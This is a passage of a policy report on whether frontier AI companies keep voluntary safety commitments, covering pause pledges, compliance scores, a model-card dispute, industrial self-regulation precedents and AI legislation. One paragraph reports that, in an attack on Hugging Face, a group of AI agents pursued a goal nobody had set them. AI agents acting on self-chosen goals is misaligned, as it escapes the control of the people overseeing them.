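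A developer that expects 0 if it complies alone would reason this way, so the episode fits the theory fairly well. But it isn't a clean test, because the ambiguous thresholds and the unattainable security standard would have caused trouble even without rivals. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because it expected rivals to take advantage, not because they had.

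PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the pause as central to the policy, and the change understandably damaged trust. Anthropic had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at what it called reasonable cost, but it dropped the pause before having to make a much larger sacrifice. In its defence, the company could have kept the pledge and defined the later levels so loosely that it would never have had to pause. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's purpose.

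Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a conditional commitment, under which Anthropic aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A sensible player in a coordination game would behave this way. The conditional promise is also better than the old one in a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals that race lose the benefit of Anthropic's restraint. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is confident, and if every developer waits to be confident in the others, nobody starts. The newsletter Tech Trenches dismissed a similar offer that Anthropic made in June 2026 as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

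Anthropic's original policy influenced rivals without any agreement. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success for the race to the top. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and companies can copy a standard that is too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic's example leads other companies both to race faster and to adopt a poor standard.

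### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had set them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In terms of the two games, he was telling his competitors that the payoff from racing alone was much lower than they thought.

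He also argued that a slowdown had become more useful. A pause in 2023 would have achieved little, he wrote, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the problems of later ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so he thought even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models, but outside evaluators would confirm that they took enough time to make them safe. He wanted legislation, but thought companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

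OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on the same day. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said of embedded evaluators, "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Hassabis was also supportive, that Trump refused, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

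Altman's reply is evidence of reciprocity. One company made a burdensome offer of access, and its main rival matched it within hours, though no law required either to do so. If the evaluators share their findings, they could also expose breaches sooner. But Altman matched only the first of Amodei's three steps, the one that slows a developer least. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither he nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Agreeing to a common limit on progress would have been a much harder test, and Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

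In November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a better one. A concession like this can persuade rivals that a leader means to cooperate, if they can see it and believe it is a real sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that rivals could do either. Outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work that replaced the training, and Anthropic kept releasing products as usual. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

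The newsletter is right that six weeks proves little about how Anthropic would behave under greater pressure. But Fudenberg and Koh would expect a successful slowdown to begin with a short delay by a leading company. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down first while the follower races to catch up. The two have to hold back together only once they are level, and no pair of frontier developers has yet reached that point.

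## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

More than three years have passed since AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and more than two since they made others in Seoul in 2024. Neither set came with penalties or an inspector, so their record since then is the most direct evidence on the second premise, that the parties will keep an agreement without an enforcer.

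### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find their faults, a practice called red-teaming.
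2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Label AI-generated audio and images, for example with a watermark.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, including their limitations and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
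8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are fairly easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model or offers a reward for reporting flaws. Others are almost impossible to break. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which nearly any project would satisfy. The July text's promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that never built one had few obligations.

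Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the commitments affirmed the White House practices almost word for word and added new duties. Each company had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework with its threshold for intolerable risk. Companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

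The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of these to check because it specifies a document and a deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on the list, so by METR's count more than a third missed a deadline they had accepted nine months earlier.

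The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own threshold and the text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they publicly explain why.

### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had kept the promise, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so the scores do not reflect later changes.

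Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. Such disagreement matters for self-enforcement because a company has to recognise a breach before it can retaliate.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent.

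| Commitment | How easily can outsiders check it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | Easily, for companies with audio or image models | 92% |
| Public reporting | Easily, though the text sets no deadline | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Hardly, because the wording is so general | 55% |
| Sharing information | They can see who joins a forum, but not what members share | 53% |
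| Red-teaming | Partly; the text lists risks but not how much testing is enough | 35% |
| Help with society's problems | Hardly, because so much would count | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Easily, because a reward has to be public to work | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Poorly, because companies keep the details secret | 23% |

Companies scored best on labelling, but that result is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and automatically received the points. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

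The worst result, the average score for model weight security, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report it as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir scores zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Both are low, but they may not show that security is weak, since even a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

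Secrecy can't explain the low score for rewards, because a reward only works if people know about it. But the scoring was a little harsh. Companies had promised either to set up rewards for reporting flaws or to include AI systems in an existing programme, and the researchers counted these as two indicators. Google, for instance, did the second and got half marks, though it had arguably kept the promise in full. If either is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise. The other eight showed no sign of having done either, though all but Apple had had at least fifteen months.

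Companies kept their commitments best where doing so also helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models could do. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The theory of self-enforcing agreements predicts this pattern, but it is weak support for the second premise, because companies have a reason to do what is profitable whether or not they promised to.

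### The safety frameworks

Publishing a safety framework keeps the Seoul promise only if the document commits the company to something. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

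A company can publish its framework on time and still give its rivals little to rely on. For example, if it commits to "appropriate" safeguards at a "high" level of risk, it can hardly break that promise, and its rivals learn almost nothing about when it would stop.

### The AI Safety Index in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

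The table also lists the scores from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* and shows which companies were among the first to sign in Seoul.

| Company | Original Seoul signatory? | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
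| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu AI) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in score mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions. xAI's score fell further, but the company did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers may have had less information.

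The index mostly measures how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, and only a few indicators concern past promises. But in the lower half of the table, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored about as badly as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not. This suggests that outsiders could learn little about a company's safety practices from whether it had signed. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full safety framework.

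Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since a company can publish one whether or not it releases its weights. The article also notes that several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Reviewers who thought the danger remote would probably have given higher grades, though the order of the companies might not have changed much.

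Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not contain had no such exception, so these changes go against its spirit. It is harder to say whether they break it, because the companies set the thresholds and may revise their approach if they explain why. Either way, this is a bad sign for the second premise, because several leading companies have loosened the promise that would cost them the most.

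The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it excludes that summer's incidents and anything the companies have done under the Accord.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to establish a breach even when the facts are fairly clear. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company describes how it built and tested a model. Anyone could use the model free of charge. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, gives this sequence:

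- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental".
- **9 April:** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested it.
- **16 April:** Google published a model card, 22 days after the release. It did not mention outside testing.
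- **28 April:** Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

Critics said Google's missing model card violated both the White House and the Seoul commitments (Fortune, 2025). Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google published a longer technical report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its word. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose who the outside testers were and when they ran their tests.

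Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the company also said that the institute received the model only after its release in March.

The strength of the complaint depends on which promise it concerns. In Seoul, Google had promised to assess risks before deploying a model. Publishing a report late doesn't show that it failed to do so, and the text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment. The complaint is stronger under the White House promise to publish reports on significant new models, but that promise sets no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept it, either three weeks late or on time.

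The complaint is strongest on the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. A reporter asked Google about this directly in April, and Google did not answer properly until August. This promise also has no deadline, but a company can hardly be keeping a promise to explain something while it declines to explain it. On a plain reading, Google broke this commitment for about five months and then largely met it.

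Google's first defence, that the release was experimental, is weak because it advertised the model as beating competitors "by meaningful margins". OpenAI also relied on a definition when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reported. OpenAI had a better case, because its own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. But if a company decides when its own promise applies, the promise is least likely to constrain it when a release is urgent.

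Four developers agreed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let governments test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The lawmakers could make a specific complaint against Google because they had a written commitment to quote. Nobody had the authority to rule on the complaint, and the company faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. The publicity had some effect, since Google gave more detail about its testers after the letter than before it.

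### What the scores leave out

A compliance score built on public documents combines two things. Let *a* be the share of its promises that a company has carried out, and *d* the share of those that it has documented in public. Then

score = *a* × *d*

The average score of 53 per cent could mean that companies did everything they promised and documented 53 per cent of it, or that they did 59 per cent and documented 90 per cent of that. If the documents are truthful, companies have done at least as much as the score indicates, but otherwise they may have done less. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to take official company reports as true because it cannot check them.

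The scores are also a poor guide to how safe a company is. A developer that openly publishes alarming test results and releases the model anyway will score better for transparency than a careful competitor that says nothing. Wang and colleagues consistently credited steps in the right direction, even where a company's other conduct worked against them. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The point does not mean that Meta's services were safe for children.

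### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can say that they created common practices where there had been none. A 2024 edition of METR's review compared three safety frameworks, and by the month after the French summit METR listed twelve. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, which no American law would have reached. The White House had described its commitments as only a first step towards binding rules, so it seems unfair to judge them as a finished system. On this view, an average of 53 per cent after about a year is respectable for promises that nobody could enforce.

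The growth in frameworks is the best evidence for this case, because it followed a specific promise with a deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations of all kinds are adopting policies on responsible AI, so some of the Seoul signatories would probably have written a framework anyway.

The White House scores have the same problem. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Two extra months cannot explain so large a gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members comply, but companies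 that care about safety are also more likely to join.

To separate the effect of a pledge from ordinary change, researchers would need to know what signatories did before they signed and what similar companies did without signing. Write *S* for the share of signatories that follow a practice and *N* for the share of non-signatories:

effect = (*S* after − *S* before) − (*N* after − *N* before)

Suppose that the share of signatories publishing safety tests rose from 40 to 70 per cent, while the share among other companies rose from 20 to 40 (the figures are invented). Signatories improved by 30 points and the others by 20, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 10 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That is doubtful here, because companies chose whether to sign, and almost every leading Western developer has signed at least one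 pledge.

Records from inside the companies would help more. If a developer started an insider-threat programme a month after signing, and its board papers gave the commitment as the reason, that would be good evidence of an effect. If the company had budgeted for the programme a year before signing, the pledge only described an existing plan. The practices most worth examining are those that cost money and don't attract customers, since competition gives companies little other reason to adopt them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. The 2023 text did not require such a report, but companies that wanted credit for their pledges could have published one anyway. Anthropic came closest, with a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has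 done, though the page does not show which of those things it would have done without them.

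## What the threat of law adds

Companies have kept their voluntary commitments best where doing so suited their business. A government can change what suits their business without passing a law, as long as companies believe it will impose rules if voluntary ones fail. Scholars also call this threat of law the shadow of hierarchy. It could explain why parties keep an agreement that has no enforcer of its own, but the agreement would then depend on a legislature or regulator that existed before the bargaining.

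### How the threat works

Companies may regulate themselves to prevent a stricter law, or to shape it, since legislators often copy practices that already exist. Suppose that a law would cost an industry *L*, and that self-regulation costs *c* and lowers the chance of the law from *p*₀ to *p*₁. As a way of preventing the law, self-regulation pays if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*

Let *L* be 100 and *c* be 10 (the numbers are invented). An industry that can cut the chance of a law from 30 to 15 per cent gains 15 for a cost of 10. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the industry can gain at most 5, which is less than the cost, so it has no reason to regulate itself. It also gains only 5 if the law is nearly certain and self-regulation would cut its chance from 95 to 90 per cent. The threat therefore works best when companies take it seriously but think they can still prevent the law.

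This treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but each company decides for itself whether to comply. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Suppose ten equal companies share the costs above, so that each would lose 10 under the law and pay 1 for self-regulation. A company that quietly stops complying saves 1 and raises the chance of the law by 1.5 percentage points, which adds only 0.15 to its expected costs. So a threat against a whole industry can persuade companies to set up a scheme without giving any of them enough reason to comply with it. Giving them that reason requires someone who can penalise individual companies.

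A rival view is that self-regulation can work through reputation, shared liability or expertise. Executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, companies that would pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other, and engineers in the same industry can show each other how to do things better. Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that they arose only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. That suggests reputation can be enough to start a scheme.

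### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Nick Basta, in *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the industry was trying to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

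The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. It specified which procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

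King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

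Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by 0.045 a year on a measure with a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox used a stricter method to test whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that they found no evidence that the programme helped its members reduce emissions faster, and weak evidence that membership gave some of them cover to do less.

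The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox estimate that after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. They suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Differences in reporting could also explain their result, since members may have reported their emissions more carefully from the start and so looked dirtier. The study measures only emissions, while the codes also covered accidents, transport and emergency planning.

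The chemical case suggests that signing a safety agreement may not show that an AI developer will follow it. The chemical companies had a collective interest in a better reputation, and the worst polluters had the most to gain from sharing it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended that the regulator set strict standards, and told the industry to also police its own standards. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

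The main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. Its title comes from a remark by the chief executive of Detroit Edison that each licensed operator was a hostage of every other. One more bad accident could close every plant in the country, because utilities had other ways to make electricity.

INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO then shares the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives. One executive, who called this management by embarrassment, told Rees that the top performers "puff up and get a big smile", while those at the bottom have to discuss their problems in front of everybody.

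INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that the inspectors softened their wording because chief executives worried about what the reports might expose them to. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) says that INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and that INPO's chief executive later said this made discussions more candid. Wider disclosure had made INPO's reports less honest, and requiring AI auditors to publish everything could do the same to theirs.

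Embarrassment did not always make a company fix its problems. From late 1984, INPO repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some operators were sleeping on the job. It sent inspectors back, and its president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but the problems continued for more than two years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's senior managers, and the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

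Peer pressure contributed, because the regulator had not asked the company to replace its managers. But the company faced that pressure for years before it changed, and by then it had a closed plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. They quote Rees, who later described the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

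American nuclear plants did improve. Their output rose from less than 50 per cent of the maximum possible in the early 1970s to about 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also mention mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliable output. There were no plants outside INPO to use as a comparison group, so the evidence for its effect is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care.

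INPO also missed some serious failures. David Lochbaum argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2008) that INPO's standards are meant to be well above the legal minimum, so successful enforcement would correct a declining plant before it broke the law. He listed several plants where this had not happened, including Davis-Besse, which had come close to a serious accident.

### What made the difference

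Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, attributes INPO to shared liability, because under the Price-Anderson Act operators would help pay for a serious accident at any plant. He stresses that no statute or presidential order created INPO, and that a plant outside it would find insurance almost impossible to get. This is a good explanation of why utilities cared about each other's plants. But Congress had passed Price-Anderson more than twenty years before the Three Mile Island accident. If Devanney is right, the nuclear industry needed a law to give its members a shared interest, even if it did not need the threat of a new one.

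The next table compares the two schemes with the Accord. Applying them to AI is this report's own comparison.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Accord in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company? | The company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities | An internal team and an auditor hired by the company |
| Who learns the result? | The trade association | The company; other chief executives see its grade, and the regulator hears of serious problems | The company's own board |
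| Who can penalise one company? | The association, by expelling it | The regulator, by closing a plant, and insurers, by refusing cover | Nobody, under the Accord's own terms |
| What can a company gain by cutting corners? | Lower costs than its competitors | Fairly little, because regulators limited its prices | Possibly a decisive lead |

INPO had outside inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings, while Responsible Care at first had neither. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaigners. This hypothesis rests largely on two cases, and the two industries differed in other ways. Utilities hardly competed with each other, and there were far fewer of them than chemical companies.

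The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with compulsory third-party checks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's later view that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that the better ones often use third parties to check compliance.

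The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an external auditor. But it has no equivalent of INPO's link to the regulator, and a frontier developer has far more to gain from cutting corners than a utility with regulated prices did.

### The European Union: the law came first

In the European Union (EU), companies that sign voluntary AI rules must already comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

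The Act states these duties in general terms, and the 2025 Code of Practice fills in the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show the European Commission that it is complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information.

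OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

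The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that signs the code can still be fined, but the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

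Meta refused to sign the European code but later signed the Accord, which was less demanding and had no regulator behind it. Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to compare the strength of agreements. Signing the code was also optional, but most leading Western developers did so, probably in part because they would otherwise have had to prove compliance some other way.

It is harder to tell whether the code has made models safer. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and must publish a summary only if that is needed to deal with serious risks. So the fact that Mistral has no full public framework, which counted against it in the AI Safety Index, doesn't show that it has broken the code.

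### The United States: a threat the president opposes

The Trump administration has put much effort into reducing the threat of law. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier AI, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration doesn't oppose all AI law, though, since in March it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

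Some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked for binding federal rules. A cautious developer has good reason to want a law, because it binds rivals too. But a company with no interest in caution may also want a federal law if it replaces stricter state laws. CCIA, a trade group of technology companies, has campaigned against state bills and for a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says the aim is a "harmonized national approach" and not the removal of state law for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

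The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, may help separate these motives. It grew out of an effort by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their draft, which proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. The bill they introduced in July would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It would require independent audits and safety incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

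As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stronger state laws in place and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Continued support for the bill after these changes would be better evidence that a company wants to be regulated than support for only the original.

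Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill requiring companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. A bill this strict can affect companies even if it is unlikely to pass, because a large *L* in the earlier formula can make up for a small probability.

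The congressional elections of 3 November made legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Some Republicans are interested, and one of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican, but getting that many votes would be hard.

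The companies agreed on the December deadlines for auditors and internal controls exactly a month after the election. The timing is only weak evidence that they were trying to head off a stricter law, because the Accord had left these details open and somebody would have had to settle them whoever won. Stronger evidence would be companies missing their deadlines once the bills stalled, or adding new promises whenever a bill advanced.

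The threat also depends on how far ahead companies look. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor might sign the kind of bill he vetoes. An established company that expects to be regulated for decades has much more reason to behave well while Trump is still in office than a developer that thinks the race will be over in two years.

### Antitrust law

The threat of law gives companies a reason to regulate themselves, but antitrust law may forbid them to do it together, so they may also need legal permission to cooperate.

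Antitrust law can also prevent companies from enforcing an agreement they have lawfully made. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's weak control over its members to antitrust rules, which often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on each other for breaking a collective agreement. When a presidential commission suggested a body like the nuclear utilities' INPO for offshore drilling in 2011, the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* observed that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that affect regulated utilities less. Frontier developers resemble the oil companies here, since they compete directly and guard their technical secrets.

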